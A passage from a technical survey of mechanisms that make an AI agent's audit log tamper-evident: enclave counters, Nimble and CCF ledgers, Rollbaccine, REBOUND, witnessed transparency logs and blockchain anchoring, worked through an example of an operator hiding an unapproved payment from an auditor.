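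*Pallas and Aegis* (Decouchant, Kozhaya and colleagues, 2026) treats a restarted enclave as a new member, which avoids the overhead of saving every vote in a ROTE group. The enclave generates a new random identifier and asks to join, and the other members vote on the request as they would on any transaction. It can vote only from the start of the next session, a fixed number of rounds later. Each machine has at most one approved enclave per session, so a clone may keep running but its votes do not count.

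Pallas, the resulting protocol, needs 2f + 2u + 1 members to tolerate f malicious machines and u crashed enclaves. To tolerate one of each, it needs five members, while ROTE needs four helpers. However, ROTE only has to store one writer's number and does not order requests from many clients. In a test across four European regions with empty transactions, a comparable protocol that used ROTE had 41% lower throughput than Pallas and 29% higher latency. With seven members, of which up to three restarted in every session, Pallas lost at most 13% of its throughput. The ROTE-based protocol and Achilles, an earlier design that also lets restarted members rejoin, slowed down far more in the same test, because whenever the member leading a round crashed, the other members had to wait for a timeout. With 41 members and 20 restarting, Pallas lost 69% of its throughput.

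### What a log writer gains, and who should run the members

A counter kept by a group of enclaves does not wear out, and using it adds a few milliseconds per log entry. The group's members learn very little about the logging machine. In ROTE, they see one counter for the whole machine, which reveals how often its programs save data but nothing about the log entries.

In the April audit, the audit enclave sends the auditor's nonce to the logging enclave, which fetches its counter value from the group before it signs the log head. The operator can still supply the backup from entry 1,100 or a log truncated after entry 1,149, but it cannot get a fresh signature for either. If the operator blocks the messages, the audit enclave gets no answer.

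This protection fails if the operator runs every member. The operator can shut down all the machines, set up a new group with every counter at zero, and give the logging enclave 1,200 entries in which entry 1,150 is a harmless lookup. The new counters will match the new log. Narrator's blockchain check would stop this on the old machines, but new machines have no earlier entry on the blockchain. The auditor therefore has to record the members' public keys when the log begins and accept later signatures only from a logging enclave that belongs to that group. For the same reason, the operator cannot be the administrator who sets up a ROTE group.

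The operator should run no more than f members, because it has physical access to its own machines and an auditor should assume that it can break their protection. If the group must also keep working when the operator switches its members off, the operator should run no more than u. In a group of four with f = 1 and u = 1, the operator can therefore run one member, leaving three for others, such as the auditor, a cloud provider and an industry body. Each of these should run only one, because two members run by the same party can go offline together and stop the group.

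Spreading a group across separate organisations also reduces the risk from accidents. All these groups depend on enough members staying up, and a power cut could erase every copy at once if they are all in one data centre. If more than f of Narrator's members are down together, none of them can complete a restart, and the group cannot recover. But distance makes updates slower. At 45 to 50 milliseconds per update, a log that handles one update after another can save only about 20 updates a second. With 200 busy agents, each update would have to carry at least five entries, and an entry would wait for its batch before the group protected it.

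A log may outlast the machines that protect it. ROTE has no procedure for replacing group members. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) considers such a procedure critical for production systems, and Nimble provides one.

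## Append-only ledgers run in enclaves: Nimble and CCF

Nimble, which Angel and colleagues presented at the systems conference OSDI in July 2023, lets its provider replace members of the enclave group. It also stores data, whereas ROTE stores only a number. Programs write to ledgers, which are lists of blocks that can only grow. Each ledger has its own label, and Nimble was tested with up to a million ledgers, so every agent can have its own ledger.

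### The parts of Nimble

Most of Nimble runs outside enclaves. Programs called coordinators take requests from clients, and ordinary cloud storage keeps every block of every ledger in a hash chain. Clients trust neither of these, only a small program called an endorser, which runs in an enclave and holds just the tail of each ledger in memory: the newest block, the hash of the block before it, and the number of blocks. An endorser has no command that returns a ledger to an earlier tail. Several endorsers keep the same tails, so the tails survive if one endorser crashes.

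A dishonest provider can switch the service off, so enclave code cannot guarantee that requests finish. Angel and colleagues therefore use the enclaves only to ensure that a completed answer is correct, and leave availability to the untrusted parts. This keeps the trusted code to about 2,300 lines, few enough for a customer to realistically read.

Each endorser creates a key pair when it starts, and attestation ties the public key to the endorser's code. The hash of the public keys in the first group of endorsers becomes the Nimble service's permanent identity, and every endorser signature covers this identity.

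### Three calls and a receipt

Clients use three calls:

- `new_ledger(label)` creates an empty ledger. Endorsers refuse a label that already exists.
- `append(label, block, expected index)` adds a block. An endorser accepts it only if the expected index is one higher than its current number of blocks.
- `read_latest(label, nonce)` returns the newest block and its position.

For an append, the coordinator first updates the cloud storage and then sends the request to the endorsers. It collects matching signatures from a majority of them as the receipt. The signatures on a read cover the label, the tail, the position and the client's nonce.

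Suppose the payment agent's logging enclave appends one log head per entry, so block 1,150 holds the head of the first 1,150 entries. A dishonest provider could try three attacks.

If the provider answers a read with a stale block, 1,100, it cannot produce a valid receipt, because no old receipt contains the read's new nonce and endorsers sign only their current tail.

Endorsers do not check who requested an append, so the provider can add a block of its own. To prevent readers from trusting such a block, the logging enclave signs each block it writes with a key that never leaves the enclave, and readers reject a tail without that signature. The provider's block can still make the ledger unusable, but readers will not accept it as the log head.

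The provider can replay a write by appending the genuine block 1,100 again as block 1,151. The reader rejects the copy because the logging enclave's signature covers position 1,100, while the receipt gives position 1,151.

The expected index also limits cloned enclaves. If two copies of the logging enclave both try to append block 1,150, at most one can get a majority. The other has to read the ledger again before it can continue.

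### Why a receipt proves freshness

A system is *linearizable* if every operation appears to take effect at one moment between its start and its end. A read that starts after a write has finished must therefore reflect that write. With three endorsers, E1, E2 and E3, the argument runs as follows:

1. The logging enclave has a receipt for block 1,150, so at least two endorsers signed it, say E1 and E2. Each had moved its tail to 1,150 before signing.
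2. An endorser's position never falls. If E1 crashes, it loses its signing key along with its memory, so it cannot return with an old tail and sign again.
3. The audit enclave then draws a nonce and gets a receipt for its read. Two endorsers must have signed the same tail, position and nonce.
4. Any two of the three endorsers include E1 or E2. That endorser signed after the nonce existed, when its position was already at least 1,150.
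5. The two signatures agree, so the receipt's position is at least 1,150.

The same argument works for any number of endorsers, because two majorities always share a member.

If E3 missed the last append, it signs position 1,149 while E1 signs 1,150, so the two signatures do not make a receipt. The coordinator then sends E3 the missing block from storage. During constant writing, the endorsers might never agree long enough to answer a read, so Nimble can attach a waiting read to the next append and have each endorser perform both in one atomic step.

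The argument fails if the attacker breaks even one endorser's hardware. If E2 signed the old position 1,149 along with the lagging E3, the stale receipt would be valid. Nimble tolerates no compromised endorsers (f = 0 in ROTE's terms), so an operator under audit should run none of them.

Angel and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to prove the safety of the core protocol even if the coordinators and storage behave arbitrarily. The proof covers a fixed group of endorsers, and the paper gives only a proof sketch for replacing them. The endorsers are separate programs in Rust and C++, so the Dafny proof does not rule out mistakes in their code.

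### Replacing endorsers without creating a fork

A provider has to replace endorsers when they crash or their machines need servicing. It would be unsafe to just start E4, E5 and E6, have a coordinator copy the tails to them, and direct clients to the new group. The coordinator is untrusted and could hand over the tail from position 1,149. Even if it copied the right tails, the old endorsers would still have their signing keys, so the operator could append the unapproved payment through the old group and a harmless lookup through the new one, then show each auditor whichever ledger it preferred.

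Nimble prevents both attacks with a three-step handover:

1. **Finalize.** The coordinator gives each old endorser the new group's public keys. The endorser signs its tails together with the key lists of both groups, then erases its signing key.
2. **Initialize.** The coordinator gives the new endorsers the service's identity, the old group's keys and a set of tails. They accept these without checking them and sign what they received.
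3. **Activate.** The coordinator gives each new endorser the signatures from the first two steps and any blocks that some old endorsers had missed. The new endorser starts work only if a majority of the old group has finalized in favour of this new group, a majority of the new group holds the same tails, and adding the missing blocks to the old tails gives exactly those tails.

Since E1 and E2 confirmed block 1,150, any majority of the old group includes at least one of them. That endorser's signed tail is at 1,150 or later, and activation can only add blocks, so the new group cannot start at 1,149. At most one old endorser still has its key, so the old group can no longer produce a receipt. Each old endorser names only one successor group, so a majority cannot name two rival groups.

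The service keeps its identity when its endorsers change. An auditor who recorded that identity in March can therefore verify a receipt in April from endorsers created since then, after checking their attestations.

Nimble stops serving requests during the handover, which took 0.8 seconds with 100,000 ledgers and 7.1 seconds with a million. The provider has to start the handover, and the code published by Angel and colleagues includes a command-line tool for this.

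### Losing the majority

If two of three endorsers crash, the third can neither issue a receipt nor complete a handover. The provider still cannot pass off old data as current, but the ledger can never accept another block. Angel and colleagues suggest that customers periodically save copies of their ledger tails. After such a failure, the customer can compare its copy with the provider's, check the receipts and ask for a new Nimble service that starts from the newer copy. The provider cannot start one without the customer's request.

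In an audit, however, the customer is the operator, which might welcome a restart from an old copy. The auditor should therefore treat a change of identity as a break in the record and compare the new starting point with any receipts it holds.

### How fast Nimble is

Angel and colleagues ran three endorsers in separate data centre zones on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The table shows their results with endorsers on AMD SEV-SNP machines.

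| Storage behind Nimble | Peak appends per second | Median time per append | Peak reads per second | Median time per read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-memory store | about 50,000 | under 2.5 ms | about 50,000 | under 2.5 ms |
| Azure Table, copied across regions | about 2,600 | 30–40 ms | about 50,000 | under 3 ms |

The in-memory store kept no copies and would lose its blocks in a crash, so its figures are a best case. With Azure Table, some appends took up to two seconds. Reads stayed fast because each endorser keeps the newest block and can answer without the storage.

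A program that waits for each receipt before the next append can write only 25 to 33 blocks a second to one ledger on Azure Table. That is plenty for the payment agent, but the 200 busy agents that share a log together write 100 entries a second, so they would need to put at least four entries in each block or each use a separate ledger.

### Storing a log head for a later audit

A log head reveals the length of the log but not its contents, so the logging enclave can store heads in Nimble and leave the entries with the operator. When the log begins, the auditor records the Nimble service's identity, the ledger's label and the logging enclave's public key. To log the payment as entry 1,150, the logging enclave then takes these steps:

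1. It computes the head, which contains the number 1,150 and the hash h₁₁₅₀, and signs it together with the label and position.
2. It saves the entry and the signed head in the operator's storage.
3. It appends the signed head to the ledger with expected index 1,150.
4. It checks the receipt and only then lets the payment go out.

If the machine crashes between steps 2 and 3, storage is one entry ahead of the ledger. After the restart, the logging enclave finds the saved head and completes the append. If the first request was only delayed, the expected index prevents a second copy from entering the ledger.

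The operator could also cause this crash on purpose, hide the saved head and submit a different entry 1,150. With a plain hardware counter, this produced two valid files with the same number. Nimble's ledger also stores the hash, so only the version whose head reached the ledger passes an audit.

In April, the audit enclave generates a nonce and calls `read_latest`. It checks the receipt, the logging enclave's signature and the position, then recomputes the hash chain over the log the operator supplies. The head stored in the ledger covers 1,200 entries, so neither the backup from entry 1,100 nor the log cut after entry 1,149 will match. The accountants get the same head if they use the same identity and label, which prevents a split view.

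### CCF: the whole service inside enclaves

The Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) runs the application, its data and the replication protocol inside enclaves. A group of organisations governs a CCF service, while a cloud provider can run the machines (Howard, Alder and colleagues, *Confidential Consortium Framework*, 2023). Microsoft uses CCF for its Azure Confidential Ledger service. CCF could store an agent's full log, with private entries encrypted on disk.

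In CCF, a primary node carries out requests, records the changes in a ledger and copies the ledger to the other nodes. At intervals it computes the root of a Merkle tree, a single hash that covers the whole ledger, signs it and adds the signature to the ledger. A transaction is committed once a majority of nodes hold both it and a later signature. A client can then get a receipt containing the signed root and the hashes that link the transaction to that root. The application can attach further data to a receipt, such as a log head.

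A crashed CCF node never resumes from its own disk, because the disk may be out of date. It rejoins as a new node with a new key, and the remaining nodes bring it up to date. CCF therefore needs no hardware counter or separate rollback service.

This design requires much more trusted code, about 55,500 lines according to what CCF's developers told Angel and colleagues. Its replication protocol began as Raft, a standard protocol for tolerating crashes, but has changed so much that Raft's proofs no longer cover it. In *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) modelled the protocol in TLA+, a language for describing distributed systems, and compared the model with records of the program's behaviour. They found six serious bugs, five of which could have broken safety. One allowed nodes to delete committed entries from the end of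 their ledgers. The developers fixed all six before any of them affected users.

The TLA+ checks of CCF covered only a limited set of situations, so they give less certainty than a proof like Nimble's. But they included changes to the group of nodes and the behaviour of the actual code, which Nimble's proof leaves out.

### CCF's early replies and stale reads

CCF's primary replies to a request before the other nodes have copied the result. If the primary then fails, the transaction can become invalid even though the client has already received an answer. A payment agent that logs to CCF must therefore wait until the entry's status is "committed" before it sends the money.

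Ordinary reads can also miss committed writes, because any node can answer a read from its own copy and CCF does not record the read in the ledger. In their verification work, Howard and colleagues found a 12-step example with four seconds of automated checking. The other nodes elect a new primary while the old one is still running, the new primary commits a write, and the old primary answers a read without it. Howard and colleagues consider this rare and do not plan to change it, because most applications can tolerate slightly old reads.

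However, an operator that controls the network could cause this sequence deliberately by delaying messages. The old primary steps down if it does not hear from enough nodes within a set time, which limits how long the attack can last. An audit enclave can avoid the problem by using a transaction that writes, because CCF guarantees that such transactions, once committed, take effect in an order consistent with real time. The logging application could offer a call that records the auditor's nonce with the current log head and attaches both to the receipt. Once that transaction commits, the recorded head includes every entry committed before the request.

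### How CCF recovers from a lost majority

CCF can restart after losing most of its nodes, even from a single copy of the ledger files, though that copy may lack some committed transactions. The governing group's members must approve the restart, by majority vote under CCF's default rules, and their approval specifies the old and new service identities. Each such restart changes the service identity, so clients can tell that the service may have gone back to an earlier state.

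Members must also submit recovery shares to decrypt the private data. CCF splits the secret that protects the encryption key into n shares. Any k of them can rebuild the secret, while fewer reveal nothing about it. With five members and k = 3, an operator that controls two members cannot decrypt the old ledger. The shares protect secrecy but do not show whether the ledger copy is current, so an auditor who is a member should compare the copy with its own receipts before voting to reopen the service.

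### Rollbaccine: protection below the file system

Programs have to call Nimble or run on CCF to get their protection. Rollbaccine, the disk-copying system by Chu and colleagues, avoids this requirement because it is a Linux kernel module between the file system and the disk. It encrypts each write and sends a copy to a backup machine. By default there is one backup.

Programs already mark the writes that must survive a crash, such as a database's record of a completed payment. Rollbaccine waits for the backup to confirm these writes and copies the rest in the background. It keeps hashes of the disk's contents in enclave memory on both machines. A restarted machine fetches the hashes from the other one, scans its own disk and replaces anything out of date. For a 600-gigabyte disk, fetching the 2.4 gigabytes of hashes took 11 seconds and the scan took about six and a half minutes. If the operator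 destroys the memory of both machines at once, Rollbaccine stops, so it still detects the rollback but cannot repair it.

An attacker could also pretend that a machine had crashed, start a replacement and keep both running. Rollbaccine gives each restarted machine a new identity and uses a small CCF service to record which machines currently belong to the group. The customer or a third party issues the identities, and in an audit the issuer should not be the operator.

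Rollbaccine cut PostgreSQL's throughput by 15%. In the mail-server test, which forces data to disk every four operations, throughput fell 71% and operations took 2.7 times as long. Chu and colleagues also compared Rollbaccine with Nimble on HDFS, a file system for large data sets. Angel and colleagues' version of HDFS appends to Nimble once per 100 operations, so the most recent tens of milliseconds of work can be rolled back. When Chu and colleagues changed this to one append per operation, throughput fell below 100 operations a second, and Rollbaccine was 208 times faster.

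Rollbaccine protects programs that read the disk of the machine it runs on. An audit enclave on another machine would still need the logging machine to sign its current log head together with a nonce.

### HarborMaster: detection through cause and effect

Nimble and Rollbaccine slow a program down when it has to wait for other machines to confirm a write. *HarborMaster* (Mishra, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) avoids this coordination for clusters of cooperating enclaves. It records which events depend on which others, and a separate auditing service looks for events whose causes are missing.

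For example, the payment agent might send a second agent a message after writing entry 1,150, and the second agent might log receiving it. If the operator then restores the payment agent's log to entry 1,100, the second agent's record refers to an event that is no longer in the payment agent's history. Mishra and colleagues measured a logging overhead of 8% to 35% on AMD SEV-SNP machines, and the protected application still scaled linearly as they added machines.

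This approach suits teams of agents that exchange many messages. A lone agent leaves fewer records to compare, and the comparison cannot reveal a missing entry if no other machine recorded an effect of it.

### Restoring a backup with permission

A ledger that only moves forward will also reject backups that honest operators try to restore. Administrators could keep their own list of approved backups, but Burke and colleagues point out that the list would itself sit in untrusted storage, where an attacker could replace it with an old version whose signature is still valid. An administrator might then restore a backup that the organisation had since withdrawn as unsafe.

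REBOUND, a system by Burke and colleagues, treats a restore as a new step forward. Once its protected program, the reference monitor, has approved and recorded a restore, it raises the counter and includes the history and the policy decisions in the newly signed state. An old list of backups, or one that includes a withdrawn version, does not match this state. In tests on a system that builds and releases software, REBOUND added less than a second to simple builds and under 5% to the time for complex ones. Querying the history took less than 13 milliseconds after 100 releases.

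An agent's logging enclave could use the same method with a Nimble ledger. If the disk failed on 28 March after entry 1,160 and the newest backup ended at entry 1,100, the procedure would be:

1. The logging enclave reads the ledger, finds the head for 1,160 entries and refuses to resume from the backup.
2. The operator requests a restore, and the people named in the policy approve it.
3. The logging enclave writes entry 1,161, which records the approvals, the reason and the missing range, 1,101 to 1,160.
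4. It continues the hash chain from h₁₁₆₀, which it takes from the ledger, and appends the new head as block 1,161.

In April the audit enclave recomputes the chain up to h₁₁₀₀ and checks the result against ledger block 1,100. It then resumes from h₁₁₆₀ at entry 1,161. The 60 missing entries include the unapproved payment, so the query must return "undecidable" instead of 0. If another copy of those entries turns up, the auditor can use the stored h₁₁₆₀ to check that they are genuine.

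An operator could still stage a disk failure to hide the payment. The auditor could see from the record which 60 entries disappeared, when the operator restored the backup, and who approved the restoration. The policy should therefore require approval from someone outside the operator's organisation, who can ask to examine the failed disk before the log continues.

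## Transparency logs and independent witnesses

A log head protects an auditor only if someone outside the operator's control holds it. With a hash chain, a verifier connecting the head for entry 500,000 to the head for entry 1,000,000 has to process the hashes of all the entries in between, about 16 megabytes. A transparency log arranges the hashes in a tree, so a proof of less than a kilobyte can show that a new head extends an old one. Outside parties called witnesses can then check and sign every head without seeing any entries.

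The best-known transparency logs are those of Certificate Transparency, which publicly record the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, notes that the same mechanism could log any binary data.

### A Merkle tree over eight entries

In a Merkle tree, each entry has a leaf hash, each pair of neighbouring hashes has a parent hash, and the hash at the top is the root. The tree below covers eight payments and uses another toy hash. Each leaf hash is (3 × amount) mod 97, and each parent hash is (7 × left child + right child) mod 97.

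| | Entries 1–2 | Entries 3–4 | Entries 5–6 | Entries 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts | 40, 15 | 62, 90 | 25, 33 | 71, 8 |
| Leaf hashes | 23, 45 | 89, 76 | 75, 2 | 19, 24 |
| Hashes of pairs | 12 | 20 | 42 | 60 |
| Hashes of halves | 7 (entries 1–4) | | 63 (entries 5–8) | |
| Root | 15 | | | |

In RFC 9162, a leaf is the hash of the byte 0x00 followed by the entry, and a parent is the hash of the byte 0x01 followed by the two child hashes. Without these prefixes, an operator could pass off two joined child hashes as an entry.

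An *inclusion proof* shows that one entry belongs to the tree. Suppose a verifier has the root 15, the tree size 8 and entry 6, a payment of 33. The proof consists of 75, 60 and 7, the three hashes that the verifier needs but cannot compute alone.

1. The leaf hash of 33 is 2.
2. The neighbour 75 is on the left: 7 × 75 + 2 = 527, which leaves 42.
3. The neighbour 60 is on the right: 7 × 42 + 60 = 354, which leaves 63.
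4. The neighbour 7 is on the left: 7 × 7 + 63 = 112, which leaves 15, the root.

The entry's position determines which side each neighbour is on. If the payment were 34, the same steps would give 36 instead of 15.

A *consistency proof* shows that a larger tree begins with the same entries as a smaller one. Suppose the verifier has an old root of 7 for four entries and a new root of 15 for eight. The old tree is now the left half of the new one, so the proof is just the hash of the right half, 63. The verifier computes 7 × 7 + 63 = 112, which is 15 modulo 97 and matches the new root.

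If the operator had meanwhile changed payment 4 from 90 to 9, the new root would be 60, and the check would fail. With the toy hash, the operator could cheat by sending 11 instead of 63, because 7 × 7 + 11 = 60. With SHA-256, cheating this way would require finding two inputs with the same hash. Proofs are longer when the old size is not a power of two. For example, a proof from three entries to eight takes four hashes.

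In a log of a million entries, an inclusion proof needs at most 20 hashes (640 bytes), because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Laurie and colleagues give an upper limit of ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes for a consistency proof, which is 21 hashes (672 bytes) for the same log.

Newer logs publish the tree as ordinary files called tiles. In *tiles* (2026), a software package for such logs, each hash tile holds up to 256 hashes and covers up to eight levels of the tree. Because a stored tile never changes, web caches can easily serve it. An inclusion proof in a log of a million entries needs at most five tiles of up to 8 kilobytes each. According to transparency.dev's *Introducing TesseraCT*, a test log on Google's cloud accepted up to 1,700 entries a second, and one on a local machine accepted 10,000. By comparison, the 200 busy agents that share a log write 100 entries a second.

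### Signed checkpoints and two histories

*Transparency Log Checkpoints*, a specification from the open project C2SP, defines a checkpoint as a short signed text that lists the log's name, number of entries and root hash on separate lines. For the payment agent at the end of March, these would be the agent's log name, 1,200 and the root hash over all 1,200 entries. The specification forbids signing two checkpoints for the same log that no consistency proof can connect.

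This rule does not stop an operator that holds the signing key from creating a split view, with the unapproved payment in the accountants' tree and a harmless lookup in the auditor's. Each party can still verify that its own log never lost or changed an entry. Laurie and colleagues concede that a log can defeat their checks in this way, so users must treat each log as a trusted third party.

The accountants and the auditor could expose the split by comparing checkpoints, an exchange called gossip. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a formal analysis, finds that gossip can identify a log that issued contradictory checkpoints. However, a misbehaving log can still break the guarantee for the monitor, the party that searches the log for suspicious entries. *Fortress* (2026) proposes that users exchange log heads through existing relationships, such as contact lists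 in a messaging app. An operator's accountants and an outside auditor may have no such relationship, so they need a common third party.

### What a witness stores and what it refuses

A witness keeps a list of logs with their public keys and, for each log, the latest checkpoint it has signed. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, also from C2SP, sets out the exchange. Suppose the witness last signed the payment log at 1,100 entries, and the log now has 1,160:

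1. The operator sends the old size, 1,100, a consistency proof and the new signed checkpoint.
2. The witness checks the log's name and signature.
3. It compares the old size with its own record.
4. It verifies the consistency proof.
5. It saves the new checkpoint to permanent storage.
6. It returns its own signature, called a cosignature, with the current time.

After that, the witness turns away the following requests.

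| What the operator submits | Response |
|---|---|
| A log that is not on the witness's list | 404, not found |
| A checkpoint without a valid signature from the log | 403, forbidden |
| The backup's checkpoint for 1,100 entries, with an old size of 1,160 | 400, because the log would shrink |
| The same checkpoint, with an old size of 1,100 | 409, with the witness's own figure, 1,160 |
| A different root for 1,160 entries | 409, conflict |
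| 1,170 entries that continue from the backup | 422, because no valid proof exists |

The witness may keep a failed request as possible evidence against the operator.

Steps 3 to 5 must run as one indivisible operation. Otherwise, a witness could check requests for 1,160 and 1,170 entries at the same time, save 1,170 and then overwrite it with 1,160. Its saved size would then be ten entries smaller than the size it had already signed.

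A witness can also lose all its records. Coproduct's *Split-Trust*, a guide to running one's own witnesses, warns that the software it supplies stores a witness's records only in memory. After a restart, the witness treats every log as new, so an operator could submit an old checkpoint as the log's first. Witnesses therefore need their own protection against rollback, even though the operator under audit does not control their disks.

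### How many signatures to demand

An honest witness never signs two contradictory histories, so a reader who trusts one witness needs only that witness's signature. A reader who does not want to depend on a single witness, which could collude with the operator, can name N witnesses and require cosignatures from any M of them.

As in ROTE, whether the operator can show two readers different histories depends on the overlap between the two groups of witnesses that sign them. Any two groups of M witnesses out of N share at least 2M − N members, and every shared member would have to sign both histories. The operator therefore fails if 2M − N is greater than f, the maximum number of dishonest witnesses.

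The reader also has to allow for witnesses that are offline, which at most N − M may be.

| Witnesses (N) | Signatures demanded (M) | Colluding witnesses tolerated | Offline witnesses tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 11 | 6 | 4 |

A simple majority of witnesses, such as three of five, cannot stop the operator from showing two readers different histories if even one witness colludes. The operator can collect signatures from witnesses 1, 2 and 3 for one history and from 3, 4 and 5 for the other. If the readers compare checkpoints, they will see that witness 3 signed both.

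The calculation assumes that both readers use the same list of witnesses. If the accountants and the auditor rely on separate sets of witnesses, the operator can show each set a different tree without any witness misbehaving. The auditor can avoid much of this risk by running a witness and requiring its signature every time.

If too many witnesses go offline, the operator cannot obtain a new valid checkpoint. Old cosignatures remain valid, and anyone can check them without contacting the witnesses, but entries written during the outage are unprotected. A returning witness reports the size it last signed, and one consistency proof brings it up to date. Since an operator could block its own connection to the witnesses, an auditor should ask what caused any long gap.

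The number of witness devices can overstate their independence. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that trusted custodians hold 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small machines built for witnessing. One Google team, TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them, so a cautious reader would count them as one party. Few available services promise reliability. Google lists only development and staging witnesses and is still preparing its production witness. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns of decent odds of encountering bugs in the service it describes.

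### What a witnessed checkpoint gives an audit enclave

When the audit enclave reads the whole log, it computes the root over all the entries and compares it with the checkpoint, so it does not need inclusion proofs. If the operator supplies the log cut after entry 1,149 with the checkpoint for 1,200 entries, the enclave rejects the log as too short. If the query covers only some entries, inclusion proofs show that each one is genuine, but not that the selection is complete.

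But the operator also supplies the checkpoint. It can submit the backup from entry 1,100 with the checkpoint that the witnesses signed at that time, and every signature will be valid. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021), design notes from a project that logs digital signatures, describes a similar attack on a monitor. The witnesses sign a long series of checkpoints, but the log gives the monitor only the early ones. Nobody has signed anything false, so there is no proof of misbehaviour. Sigsum's *checkpoint format summary* (2021) warns that basic witnessing helps with the append-only property but not with freshness.

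The current format includes a time. According to *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, a timestamped cosignature means that the checkpoint was the largest consistent one the witness had observed for that log at that time. An auditor can use this to test for freshness:

1. At 10:00 on 2 April, the auditor sends the query, a nonce and the rule that at least four of five named witnesses must have signed after 10:00.
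2. The operator asks the witnesses to sign the current checkpoint again, which they will do even if the log has not grown.
3. The enclave checks the four signatures and their times, then compares the root with the log.

The operator cannot get new signatures for the backup, because the witnesses have already recorded 1,200 entries. Any four witnesses include at least three of the four that signed the earlier checkpoint, so the operator would need three colluding witnesses. The enclave needs no clock, because the auditor supplies the earliest acceptable time, but the witnesses' clocks must be roughly right.

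This test covers only entries up to the last checkpoint that four witnesses signed before the query. With hourly checkpoints, the operator could still drop or rewrite up to an hour of entries. The test cannot reveal a payment that the agent never logged. Shiina and colleagues contrast transparency logs with enclave-run ledgers. Transparency logs need readers or witnesses to detect rollbacks and split views, while enclave-run ledgers rely on protected hardware.

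Signatures may have to stay secure for as long as the log is kept. *Transparency Log Cosignatures* recommends ML-DSA-44 for new systems because it resists quantum computers. Its signatures take 2,420 bytes each, compared with 64 for the older Ed25519. At four signatures an hour, ML-DSA-44 would take up about 7 megabytes in March.

### Keeping the entries private

Certificate logs publish all their entries, which an agent's operator cannot do. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a draft internet standard, keeps the log on the operator's machine and sends out only the checkpoints. An operator that chooses to publish them must declare the longest interval between checkpoints, so that witnesses can recognise a missing one. It must also name its witnesses, and any it runs itself do not count. A witness must compare each checkpoint with the last one it accepted and treat a mismatch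 as evidence of tampering, never as an error to retry. The operator may not claim any protection for entries after the last witnessed checkpoint.

Mih's witnesses never hold the entries, so they cannot supply a record that the operator has lost. They also cannot show that the log is the operator's only one, because the operator could create a second log under another name and have it witnessed too.

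Publishing the leaf hashes would be riskier than publishing only the roots. Suppose an entry contains the time to the second, one of 500 suppliers and a whole-euro amount up to 10,000. An outsider who knows the day has about 432 billion possibilities to try against the hash, which takes 43 minutes at ten billion hashes a minute. An inclusion proof carries the same risk for a neighbouring entry, because it contains that entry's leaf hash. Hashing a long random value with each entry, as for erased payloads, is the remedy in both cases.

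Even a checkpoint without entry hashes reveals the log's size, and a series of checkpoints reveals when the agent is busy. A competitor might learn from them when a company pays its suppliers. Mih permits operators to add dummy entries but does not define a scheme. If the payment agent padded its log to 100 entries every day, the March log would have 3,100 entries instead of 1,200. The sizes would then reveal nothing unless the agent exceeded 100 real entries in a day. The dummy entries need random contents, and the audit program has to recognise and skip them.

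### Agent records in transparency logs

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 apply these logs to agents but record different things. *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) records the creation, updating and revocation of agents' identities. *Right to History* records agents' actions at the operating-system level. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the services an agent contacts sign receipts, encrypt them for the agent's owner and publish them in a public log. *HANSARD* (2026) places recorders outside the agent at five points, including model calls and tool calls, and publishes the roots of their records.

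*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) packs each agent run into a signed file and adds it to a Merkle log whose checkpoints independent witnesses cosign. An auditor with an earlier checkpoint can prove that a logged run has disappeared. This check cannot detect a run that was never logged, and anyone with the signing key can sign a false record. In a test with 314 machines in ten regions, the system lost no records, but it accepted only 61.6 requests a second, and the slowest 1% of requests took at least 26.8 seconds.

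### Anchoring agent logs on a blockchain

Anchoring means writing a log's root to a public blockchain, which takes the place of the witnesses' records. Agent Flight Recorder, the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, calls each batch of events an epoch. If Mₜ is the Merkle root of epoch t, the value that goes onto the blockchain is

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

so that a missing epoch breaks the chain. A small program on the blockchain stores Rₜ with the hash of the previous value, the sender's identity, the epoch number and the time. If the same sender publishes two roots for one epoch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misbehaviour.

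Bindschaedler and colleagues report a cost of $2.30 for 100,000 events, assuming 100 events per anchor on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum. They also calculated prices for other batch sizes and for Ethereum itself, based on the computation they measured on a test network and assuming one event a second and an Ethereum price of $2,500.

| Events per anchor | Time covered by one anchor | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on the cheaper network |
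|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

At ten events per anchor, the payment agent would pay about $826 a month on Ethereum and 28 cents on the cheaper network. The recorder used 512 bytes of storage per event, compared with 272 for plain logging. Preparing an anchor took about 30 milliseconds and could run in the background in a real system.

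To test detection, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A hash chain alone caught nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only the changes to the last event. Adding Merkle roots caught every edit and deletion, but only anchoring exposed a forked log. Full detection depends on the evidence the verifier still holds, and they note that detecting truncation after a break-in requires copies on another machine.

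They argue that a blockchain suits disputing organisations that never agreed on a neutral log, while a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for an operator with a known auditor. Even with a blockchain, the parties must agree which program and sender identity belong to the agent. If an operator gave two auditors different identities, it could keep a separate history for each. It could also delay anchoring, so someone must watch for late anchors. The audit enclave reaches the blockchain only through the operator's network, so the auditor should look up the latest anchor independently and send it to the enclave with the nonce.

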